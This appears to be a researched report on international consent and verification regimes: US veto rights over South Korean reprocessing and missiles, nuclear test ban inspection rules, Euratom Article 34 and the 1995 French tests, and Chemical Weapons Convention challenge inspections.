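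Washington still wanted the plant cancelled and turned to other forms of pressure. It warned that Congress would reject a loan for Kori-2, South Korea's second American power reactor. According to a State Department paper in the National Security Archive's collection, $249 million in credits was at risk. A licence to ship fuel for the first reactor was also pending. France did not object to cancellation if somebody reimbursed its contractor, which had spent $4 million.

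South Korean officials refused in September 1975 and again that autumn. They said the plant was for training and research, and asked why Washington objected to it when Japan was getting a much larger one from France. American officials replied that Japan had planned its plant years earlier and did not border North Korea. They also calculated that a year of uninterrupted operation at the Korean plant could yield 20 kg of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The South Korean ambassador conceded that this point was "devastating".

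Seoul also offered to give American technicians "unlimited access" to the plant instead of cancelling it, according to an embassy cable published by the National Security Archive. Myron Kratzer, a senior State Department official, had already explained that inspection would not be enough because the main American concern was the presence of a plutonium plant in South Korea, however good the safeguards. Inspectors might have detected a diversion, but Park could have expelled them and kept the plant.

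Park ended the negotiations with France in January 1976 to avoid friction in the alliance, according to the CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Canada had helped by setting a deadline of 26 January for signing its reactor deal. Park suspended the weapons programme that December. The effect of the formal consent right is therefore hard to separate from that of other pressures. The right made the French plant far less useful, but the threat to reactors, loans and the alliance probably did more to stop the plant.

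### The 2015 agreement and the present talks

South Korea then built one of the world's larger nuclear industries without reprocessing or enriching fuel commercially. By the 2010s it wanted the same advance consent as Japan. The agreement that took effect in November 2015 gave it part of this. South Korea could carry out some early research steps in treating used fuel at existing laboratories and send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. A joint commission could discuss enrichment to below 20%, but South Korea would need written American agreement to enrich US-supplied uranium. The agreement runs until 2035, with automatic five-year renewals.

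President Trump went further in 2025. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting with President Lee* (2025) stated that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. It also announced American approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. But the support for enrichment and reprocessing was "consistent with the bilateral 123 agreement and subject to U.S. legal requirements", so it was not the consent that the agreement requires.

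Formal talks between the United States and South Korea began in June 2026. They planned a second round for July but had not set a date by late that month, according to Prokerala's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026). In the same month, the United States signed an agreement that would allow Saudi Arabia to pursue enrichment, although Trump said a day later that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that Washington could hardly keep refusing its ally South Korea what it was willing to permit Saudi Arabia.

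The submarines need a separate arrangement because a 123 agreement bars military use. In November 2026, South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the project in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s. South Korea still has no American fuel for the project, according to *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026). Seoul hopes to get it under a separate section of the Atomic Energy Act that covers military cooperation. The Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections may bring closer scrutiny, since many Democrats are cautious about nuclear transfers.

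### Limits on South Korean missiles

For a time, Washington had more success in limiting South Korea's missiles. South Korea tested its first ballistic missile, adapted from an American design, in 1978, and still needed American parts and technical help. In 1979 it agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km and a payload of 500 kg. That range was enough to reach Pyongyang from near the border, but not most of North Korea. The guidelines were a political understanding, not a treaty, and the two governments revised them four times before ending them.

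| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg at full range, more at shorter ranges |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit |

A further revision in 2020 let South Korea use solid fuel in space rockets. Solid fuel also suits military missiles, because crews can keep the missiles fuelled and launch them quickly.

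The guidelines set limits on South Korea's missiles but did not require it to submit each one for approval. Washington could refuse to raise the limits, which applied until both governments agreed on new ones. North Korea's advances made the limits harder to defend. The 2001 revision followed a North Korean rocket launch over Japan in 1998, and the 2017 revision followed North Korea's sixth nuclear test. Presidents Biden and Moon ended the guidelines in May 2021.

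### Why the allies accepted, and why the limits weakened

In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium used in power reactors outside the communist countries. A buyer that defied it risked having expensive reactors stand idle for lack of fuel. American controls on AI chip exports rely on a similar dependence. Japan and South Korea also depended on American forces for their defence, which made a serious quarrel risky even when no official threatened to withdraw protection.

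The alliance was an awkward source of leverage, though, because Park wanted a bomb largely out of fear that the Americans would leave. A threat to leave might have strengthened his reasons for building one. Lodal and Elliott warned Kissinger that stopping the French plant would not remove those reasons. The pressure could therefore work only if American protection remained credible.

Buyers came to depend less on American fuel as European companies began to sell enrichment and Japan built its own plants. The United States keeps its consent rights over used fuel when a buyer finds a new supplier, but the buyer has less to fear from losing future American deliveries. The United States also came to need its allies more. The 2025 deal included $150 billion of South Korean investment in shipbuilding, and in October 2026 a US official called South Korean companies' participation in America's nuclear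 expansion "almost mandatory" (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

Growing strength only partly explains the terms each country got. South Korea was far richer in 2015 than Japan had been in 1977, but it did not get Japan's terms. Japan had a completed plant when the dispute began, and American officials worried much less that it would build a bomb. South Korea had given up its plant before construction, and its past weapons programme counted against it. The missile limits disappeared sooner because longer-range missiles helped South Korea deter the North, as Washington wanted, whereas a South Korean bomb would have undermined American policy across the region.

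### Whether this was consent

Critics could reasonably call this arrangement hierarchical, because the United States kept its own weapons and gave neither ally a comparable say over American plants. It also did not consistently give better terms to states with better non-proliferation records. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its 2008 agreement included American consent to reprocess in a new plant under safeguards. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 and is still asking for similar consent. The embassy in Seoul reported that South Korean officials resented the "arm-twisting" at the time.

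Defenders can answer that unequal partners still bargain. Japan kept its plant and eventually won advance consent. South Korea refused Washington's demand more than once, and *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* describes scholars who think Park was willing to stop in return for concessions and delayed his decision to get larger ones. Both countries later had more alternatives and could have held out for longer, but they signed new agreements that preserved American consent rights.

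This answer is convincing for Japan in 1988 and South Korea in 2015. It is much weaker for South Korea in 1976, when refusal would have endangered both its power supply and its defence. Even in the later agreements, one side controlled something the other needed, so they are poor evidence that a state able to supply and defend itself would accept the same veto.

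## Nuclear test bans and the European Commission's say over dangerous experiments

Japan and South Korea accepted American consent rights while they relied on American fuel and protection. The nuclear powers never relied on each other in that way, so test bans are a better guide to what strong states will give up voluntarily. Over several decades, the nuclear powers gave up a great deal of testing. But they never agreed to let an outside body decide whether a particular test went ahead, and for thirty years they could not agree to let foreign inspectors check whether one had taken place. Article 34 of the treaty that founded Euratom, the European nuclear community, is the closest any legal text comes to a veto over testing, and opponents of French testing tried to use it in 1995.

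### The quarrel over inspections, 1958 to 1963

By the mid-1950s, fallout from tests in the open air had made testing widely unpopular. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anybody could police a ban. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes their plan for about 170 staffed monitoring posts on land and ten ships. With on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases, the scientists thought this network could identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

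Other countries can easily detect a nuclear explosion in the air, but an underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and parts of the Soviet Union had many earthquakes. If instruments could not show which had happened, someone would have to inspect the site. The American, British and Soviet diplomats who began negotiating a test ban in October 1958 could not agree on who should carry out inspections, how often, or whether the host country could refuse them.

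The Soviet Union first wanted, in effect, a veto over each inspection, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. It later offered a small yearly quota instead. A quota limits the number of inspections but, unlike a veto, does not let the host choose which ones to refuse. In 1961 Moscow also proposed that three administrators, one Soviet, one Western and one neutral, should run the control system and act only when all three agreed, which would have restored the Soviet veto. Washington wanted a single neutral administrator. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that the American controls would subject his country's defence programme "to the will of a third party", according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

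The American figure came from a formula that the chief American negotiator set out in a letter (Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). The United States wanted one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify, up to a maximum of 20 inspections a year. Soviet scientists put the number of such events on Soviet territory at 60 a year or fewer, which would have meant at most 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and 100 events would have brought the figure to the maximum. The Soviet figure had no comparable basis. The two sides' proposals for yearly inspections on Soviet territory changed as follows, according to the National Academies and Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

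| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| April 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a partial ban | None |

Suppose that five of 60 unidentified events in a year were secret tests, and that inspectors visited randomly chosen events. With three inspections, they would have about a 23% chance of visiting at least one test. With 12, the chance would rise to about 69%. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious events, but a government that wanted to cheat would still have found three inspections much less worrying than 12.

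Arthur Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that a quota of two or three inspections a year would really mean one, because the United States could never risk using its last inspection and would argue endlessly over whether to use the others. Dean also noticed that the Soviet proposal referred to "invitational" inspections, and he could not tell whether inspectors would have a right to come. This mattered more than the number, because if the host could refuse to invite inspectors, a quota of 20 would guarantee no more inspections than a quota of three.

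The gap narrowed in late 1962 partly because of a misunderstanding. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three inspections, apparently believing that Dean had already offered two to four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. Khrushchev told Western visitors that agreeing to three had used up his political support at home. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to Burr and Montford, but he faced strong opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Neither leader proposed five, though some participants thought it was the obvious compromise.

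Agreement on five inspections might not have produced a treaty anyway. The two sides also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations to put on Soviet soil. Moscow offered three, while Washington wanted eight to ten. They had also barely begun to settle what inspectors would be allowed to do. The National Academies doubts that either side was close to making the concessions a treaty would have required.

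Khrushchev's fear of spying had some basis. Eisenhower had thought of inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Monitoring can endanger even a state that is not cheating by revealing such weakness. Some of the American insistence on inspection came from a technical mistake. In 1959 new US data suggested that the Geneva scientists had badly underestimated the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes, but Burr and Montford note that this was wrong. Opponents of a ban would probably have found other reasons to insist on inspection without it.

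### A ban that needed no inspectors

On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the envoys answered that they would prefer a complete ban but could accept a ban on tests in three environments without inspection. The negotiators finished the text ten days later.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory. Each side could watch for violations with its own national technical means, without entering the other's country. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, limiting the ban to these three environments removed the need for inspections.

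The treaty required a real concession from the superpowers, which had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a 57-megaton Soviet bomb far too large to test underground. It also spared the public a great deal of fallout. But the superpowers could still develop new weapons, and underground testing became routine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior commanders, supported the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19. France and China, which were still building their arsenals, did not sign.

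The American draft at the Moscow talks included a form of prior approval. A state could have carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water if all the other parties agreed, so each would have had a veto. The Soviet delegation objected, and the Americans dropped the idea in return for a clause allowing states to withdraw from the treaty. Both powers evidently found it easier to accept a flat ban they could withdraw from than to ask each other for permission.

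They did keep a veto over amendments to the treaty, which need the support of a majority of the parties, including all three original nuclear powers. In 1991 a group of non-nuclear states tried to amend the treaty to ban underground tests too, but failed because the United States and Britain opposed the change.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests of any size, as the Russian account *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) points out. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1976 they signed a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals. They needed it because the device used in a peaceful explosion is essentially the same as a weapon, as the State Department's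 *PNE Treaty* explains. Without the second treaty, either side could have tested a weapon above the limit by declaring the test a peaceful explosion.

The limit was high enough to leave most weapons development possible, but it was hard to check. A seismometer measures how strongly the ground shakes, which depends on the type of rock as well as the size of the explosion. The rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan was harder than in Nevada, so American officials who relied on their experience in Nevada could overestimate the size of a Soviet test. Arguments about Soviet cheating held up the 1974 treaty in the Senate for years, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

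In 1988 the two governments tried a more direct method. Each invited the other's scientists to measure an explosion at its own test site. The American technique used a cable buried in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the power of the explosion.

New protocols in 1990 made such visits a right. When one side planned a test of more than 50 kilotons, it had to notify the other, which could measure the yield at the site with its own equipment. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the rock. Both treaties came into force that December.

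Khrushchev had refused to let foreigners search for secret tests, but Mikhail Gorbachev let them monitor announced ones on site. This was easier to accept because the host chose the time and place, and the equipment measured the power of the bomb without showing how it worked. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with Washington much more than Khrushchev had. The visitors could not stop a test, but they could report afterwards that it had exceeded the limit. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, so the Americans had little chance to use their new rights.

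### How the 1996 treaty would authorise an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its negotiators worked in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, and India blocked the text there by withholding its agreement. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where no single country could block it, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual ending for a disarmament treaty.

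The treaty provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations detect ground shaking, underwater microphones monitor the oceans, other sensors pick up very low-pitched sound in the air, and filters collect radioactive particles and gases. The host countries own and operate the stations, and every member can see the data. The organisation's staff may not declare a state guilty or innocent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, so each government has to decide for itself what the data mean.

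If a government suspects a test, it can ask for an on-site inspection and support its request with data from the network, its national technical means or both. The suspected state has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council, which would have 51 elected members, must decide within 96 hours of the request. Speed matters because the small aftershocks of an explosion fade within weeks and some of the most revealing radioactive gases decay in days.

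Negotiators argued for a long time over the default rule. Some states wanted a "red light" system, under which an inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. Others wanted a "green light" system, under which an inspection would not go ahead until the council voted in favour. They compromised on a green light that needs 30 votes. The council would also make several later decisions, and the default varies between them.

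| Decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | If the votes are not there |
|---|---|---|
| Begin an inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection takes place |
| Stop the inspection after its first report, due within 25 days | 26 in favour of stopping | The inspection continues |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 in favour | No drilling takes place |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 in favour | The inspection ends |
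| Reject the inspectors' advice to end early | 34 in favour of rejecting | The inspection ends |

The hardest step for the accuser is getting inspectors in. Twenty-two members can prevent an inspection by abstaining or staying away, so the suspected state does not need anyone to defend it openly. Once inspectors have arrived, they stay after their first report unless 26 members vote to send them home. The inspected state may also protect sensitive sites unrelated to the suspected explosion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council blocks it, so the burden is on the suspected state from the start.

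No council member can permit a test. The treaty leaves one narrow opening for peaceful explosions, which a review conference could agree to consider only by consensus. The members would then have to amend the treaty, and a single vote against the amendment would defeat it, so on paper even the smallest member could veto a superpower's peaceful explosion. No government has tried the procedure.

### Why the treaty is not in force

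The council does not yet exist because the treaty takes effect only when it has been ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors during the negotiations. Any one of them can therefore keep it out of force by doing nothing. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

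President Clinton signed the test ban treaty for the United States on the day it opened for signature. In October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and one senator voting "present". Ratification needed 67 votes. Opponents, most of them Republicans, argued that a permanent ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries could cheat undetected. No president has put the treaty to a vote since. President Putin said Russia was withdrawing its ratification to mirror the American position, but Russia remains a signatory.

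The nuclear powers have nevertheless stopped testing, apart from North Korea, the only country to explode a nuclear device this century. Its last test was in September 2017. The United States last tested in 1992, and Britain, France, China and Russia have not openly tested since 1996 at the latest. This restraint is self-imposed and has lasted for three decades. But the established powers gave up much less by stopping than a state with a new weapons programme would by never testing. There had already been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, and the weapons laboratories could use the results to check computer models of their warheads.

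The restraint has recently become less secure. In October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and the United States had conducted none by late September 2026. Trump had accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In early 2026, Washington specifically accused China of carrying out a very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020.

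Seismic data from that day are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The network works better than its designers expected, but very small explosions can go undetected or look like something else. Inspectors could visit Lop Nur only if the treaty were in force or China invited them. In the meantime, the association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites, an idea it and other groups first proposed in 2005.

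The treaty's preparatory organisation is still training for inspections it has no authority to make. In November 2026 it held an exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview in which the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, worries about states contemplating a return to testing. The organisation is also short of money, which threatens its monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). So in late 2026 the test ban consists of a working monitoring system and national promises, with no right to inspect a site if the system detects a suspected test.

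### Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty

Six European states founded Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. Its health and safety rules include a short article on dangerous experiments, which is still in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). A member state that plans "particularly dangerous experiments" on its territory must take additional safety measures and first obtain the opinion of the European Commission, which is now the EU's executive. If the experiments are liable to affect another member state, the state planning them must obtain the Commission's "assent".

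The state may ignore an opinion from the Commission. Assent is, on paper, a strong form of prior approval. The Commission decides by a majority of its members, so no government would hold a veto, and the state running the experiment could not block a refusal. If the Commission did nothing, the experiment would lack assent and could not lawfully start.

But the requirement applies only if the article covers this kind of experiment, the experiment is particularly dangerous and its effects could cross a border. The article does not specify who decides whether these conditions are met, and it does not require the state to wait while others decide. A government that concludes that any one of them is not met can start work, and its critics then have to prove it wrong.

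### The French tests of 1995

On 13 June 1995 France announced a new series of underground tests at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia. It had tested in the area from 1966 until 1991, when it paused under its own moratorium. The nearest territory of another member state was Pitcairn Island, a British possession about 800 km away. On 28 July the European Parliament asked the Commission to make sure France complied with Article 34. The Commission had no agreed definition of a particularly dangerous experiment and had to write one while France prepared to test.

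The sequence of events set out in the Court of First Instance's *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995) shows how little the article slowed them down.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August | French and Commission experts meet |
| 5 September | France carries out the first test |
| 6 September | The Commission's president, Jacques Santer, cannot yet tell Parliament whether Article 34 applies |
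| 18 to 29 September | Three Commission officials visit French Polynesia |
| 1 October | France carries out the second test |
| 23 October | The Commission finds that Article 34 does not apply |
| 27 October | France carries out the third test |

French authorities kept the visiting officials out of monitoring facilities at Mururoa, Fangataufa and Faaa, according to the Brussels newspaper European Voice (1995). The team found radiation monitoring generally satisfactory in the places it saw. *Data disclosure only fuels nuclear debate* (Mann and Ryborg, 1995) reports that the team's leader, Augustin Janssens, told a parliamentary hearing that he could not give an unreserved judgment on the whole system without full access. France supplied more data shortly before the Commission's deadline. The Commission therefore had to rely largely on what France chose to show it when deciding whether it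 had any power over the tests.

The Commission was also divided. Ritt Bjerregaard, the Danish commissioner for the environment, wanted France to stop testing until the Commission had finished its work. The Commission's lawyers advised that it had no right to demand this, and that its right to check radiation monitoring did not extend to sites under military secrecy (European Voice). In a report, the department of Édith Cresson, the French research commissioner, accused Bjerregaard's officials of asking for information that the treaty did not entitle them to. Taking France to court was also unlikely to stop the tests in time, because Bjerregaard said a case would take at least four years and France planned to finish in less than one.

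Santer told Parliament that an experiment counted as particularly dangerous if it presented a perceptible risk of significant exposure of workers or the public to ionising radiation. He said the French tests did not meet that standard, even in the worst case the Commission had considered. In its *Resolution on the statement of the Commission on nuclear tests* (1995), Parliament regretted that the Commission had not delivered its opinion before testing began.

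Santer may well have been right about the radiation. A large study later organised by the IAEA at France's request found doses too low to cause detectable illness. But Article 34 had already failed as a procedure for prior approval, because France had carried out two tests before the Commission decided whether France needed permission. Political pressure may have achieved a little more. President Chirac cut the planned series from eight tests to six (European Voice). France carried out the last one in January 1996 and signed the comprehensive ban that September.

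### Danielsson v Commission

Three residents of Tahiti, among them Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the Commission's finding. They also asked for emergency measures to suspend the finding and protect their rights until the court ruled. They argued that the tests could fracture the atoll, cause tidal waves and release radioactive material into the sea. They said suspending the finding might not be enough, because France had not waited for the Commission's assent in the past.

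France argued that a suspension, although formally only a pause, would end the test series for good, because it had promised to stop testing after May 1996 and the court would certainly not decide the main case before then. The same would be true of any project with a short deadline. The Commission told the court that annulling its finding could only make it look at Article 34 again. Annulment would not give it the power to refuse assent, which it believed it lacked in this case because, in its view, the radiation was not liable to affect another member state.

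The president of the court rejected the emergency request on 22 December 1995. Under EU law, private people could challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it affected them in a way that set them apart from everyone else. The Tahitians complained that the tests endangered the whole region, but a danger that could affect any other resident in the same way made it harder for any one person to bring a case. The president did not decide whether the tests were dangerous or whether the Commission had read Article 34 correctly.

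### Whether Article 34 covered military tests

The order also left open whether Article 34 covered military as well as civil experiments, the question on which the governments and the EU institutions disagreed most sharply. The Commission held that it did, and Parliament agreed. The article makes no exception for weapons, its purpose is to protect people's health, and fallout is equally harmful whatever the experiment was for. It is also hard to think of many civil experiments that would fit the words "particularly dangerous" as well as a nuclear explosion does.

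France told the court that the treaty's health and safety chapter did not apply to military activities. Britain went further and told its parliament that the whole treaty excluded military uses of nuclear energy, "including nuclear weapons tests" (Hansard (1995)). It took this position even though Pitcairn, the island closest to the French tests, was British. If Article 34 had applied, the British government could have pressed for the Commission's assent on Pitcairn's behalf. But Britain had nuclear weapons too, and a precedent against France could later have been used against it.

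The European Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. The case concerned the dismantling of a Royal Navy training reactor at Greenwich. The judges reasoned that applying the treaty's rules to military sites and research could compromise essential defence interests, and that the treaty contained no procedure for protecting those interests. They concluded that the drafters must have meant to leave out military activities altogether. Article 34 still applies to civil experiments.

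## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The European judges who excused military sites from the Euratom Treaty noted that the treaty had no procedure for protecting defence secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has one and covers military sites. Any of its 193 members can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control, and on paper the other member cannot refuse. The United States, Russia and China accepted this on the same terms as everyone else. The convention sets no limit on how many of these inspections a member may request or have to receive.

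The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an international body a broader right to enter the great powers' military sites than any other treaty in force. But the body's inspectors, like the IAEA's, can only report what they find. As far as the public record shows, no government had requested a challenge inspection by December 2026.

### From request to report

The right to request a challenge inspection comes from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A government that suspects a breach sends its request to the treaty's 41-member Executive Council and to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Hague-based body that carries out the inspections. The request must describe the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion, but the accuser may withhold the exact location until shortly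 before the inspectors arrive. The treaty's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the deadlines. For a site that the inspected state has never declared, they are as follows.

| Time allowed | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The director-general acknowledges it |
| Within 12 hours of the Council receiving it | The Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | The inspected state learns which site they want to see |
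| By 12 hours after they arrive | The state starts recording vehicles leaving the site |
| By 24 hours | The state accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes another |
| By 36 hours | The state brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| By 108 hours | The state lets them inside |
| Up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | The inspection lasts |
| Within 72 hours of returning to base | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
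| Within 20 days of the inspection | The inspected state sees a draft of the final report |
| Within 30 days of the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report |

The default strongly favours the accuser, unlike the default in the nuclear test ban treaty. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41, vote against it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Eleven members can therefore ensure that an inspection goes ahead by abstaining or being absent. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if both have seats, nine other members are enough. *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2006) concludes that a challenge inspection would go ahead almost automatically once a state had asked for it.

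The right extends to bases abroad. Asada gives the example of the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, on Cuban soil. Cuba could request an inspection, and the United States would be legally obliged to accept it.

The accused state has more influence over the timing. It can dispute the boundary for up to 72 hours after bringing the inspectors to the site. However, any boundary it proposes must enclose the whole area that the accuser asked to see, so it cannot use the dispute to exclude a building. Counting the 12 hours' notice, a state has up to five days to prepare. Inspectors can enter declared sites sooner, because they must reach the boundary within 24 hours and a briefing may then delay them by no more than three hours.

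While they wait outside an undeclared site, the inspectors may search departing vehicles, subject to managed access, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a 50-metre strip around the boundary. They may not search people leaving on foot or in private cars. Until the inspectors reach the boundary, the accused state itself may record what leaves. Asada calls this recording meaningless if the state intends to hide something.

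Experts whom Asada cites still think five days is tolerable, because making chemical weapons leaves traces in the equipment even after thorough cleaning. This is more reassuring for a factory than for a store of sealed shells, which soldiers could remove before the inspectors reached the site.

### Managed access at a military building

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over what they may see and do. The state must give them as much access as it can, but may take measures to protect its national security.

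Suppose an air force keeps secret radar-jamming equipment in a 40-room building, and another government suspects that some of the rooms are a nerve agent laboratory. Before the inspectors enter, officers may lock away papers, log off computers and cover the equipment. They may also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The analysis could then detect traces of a listed nerve agent without revealing the recipe for a secret coating.

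The air force may also limit the number of rooms the inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. If they choose eight of the 40 at random, the officers cannot know in advance which rooms to clean. The inspectors then have about a 61% chance of entering at least one of the laboratory's rooms if it occupies four, and a 20% chance if it occupies only one. Samples from drains or ventilation might improve these odds considerably.

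The air force might admit a single inspector to the most secret room, or let the team look in from the doorway while an officer lifts part of a cover. If it refuses all access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room is unrelated to the suspected breach.

Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant, and the inspected state can ask them to remove confidential information from the draft report. An innocent air force could therefore probably clear itself without revealing how its jammers work. A guilty one could use the same rules to keep inspectors out of incriminating rooms, and nobody at the site has the authority to overrule it. But it would have to explain each refusal, and other governments would read about it in the final report, which has to describe how much access the inspectors received.

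Some measures that protect secrets also make violations harder to find. Mathews, in the same book as Asada, describes "blinded" instruments that report only whether chemicals in a limited database are present. They could miss an agent that is not on the treaty's lists.

### How governments came to accept it

During the 1970s, Western governments wanted compulsory inspections, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted each state to rely mainly on its own means of verification. When the Soviet side agreed in principle to inspections on request, it took this to mean that the host could refuse, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. By February 1984 Moscow had accepted continuous inspection of the destruction of declared stocks, but not compulsory searches for hidden ones.

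In April 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, brought a draft treaty to Geneva that proposed what he called an "open invitation". He offered to open all American military and government-controlled facilities to inspection at short notice if other states did the same, and acknowledged that such openness "would come at a price" (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting*, 1984). The draft gave inspected states 48 hours' notice and no right to refuse.

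The American proposal would have favoured the United States. The Soviet state owned almost all industry in the country, so nearly every Soviet factory would have been open to inspection, while many American companies would have been exempt. In 1986 the United States extended its draft to private facilities that supplied the government. Moscow wanted it to cover all private plants, including those that American companies owned abroad.

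The American proposal shocked other governments, which were used to monitoring arms agreements with satellites and spies (Smithson, *Still Rudderless*, 1999). A 1984 Soviet text dismissed the draft as a ploy to prevent progress (Marxists Internet Archive). The suspicion had some basis, since Time reported in 1987 that some American hard-liners in separate talks on medium-range missiles saw strict inspection demands as a way to make Moscow reject a deal.

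That August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed very strict inspections of chemical weapons sites as well as missile sites and factories. The FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon were alarmed at what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be," Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told Time. American negotiators soon reduced their inspection demands in the missile talks.

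In 1991 the United States gave up both its claimed right to retaliate with chemical weapons and its demand for inspections "any time, anywhere". *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a critical brief from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that these concessions sped up the negotiations. The final treaty covered more places than the 1984 American draft because it included all private property, but it gave the inspected state more time and more ways to protect secrets. According to Asada, the United States also insisted on a clause that lets a state take its constitutional rules on searches into account.

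Trial inspections made the idea of challenge inspections less frightening. Britain and other countries held them at their own military sites during the negotiations, which showed officials what they could safely reveal. Practice inspections continued after the treaty took effect. Mathews describes one that simulated the whole process, from the first request through a special Council session to the final report. Such exercises test managed access well, but they are poor evidence of how a hostile government would behave.

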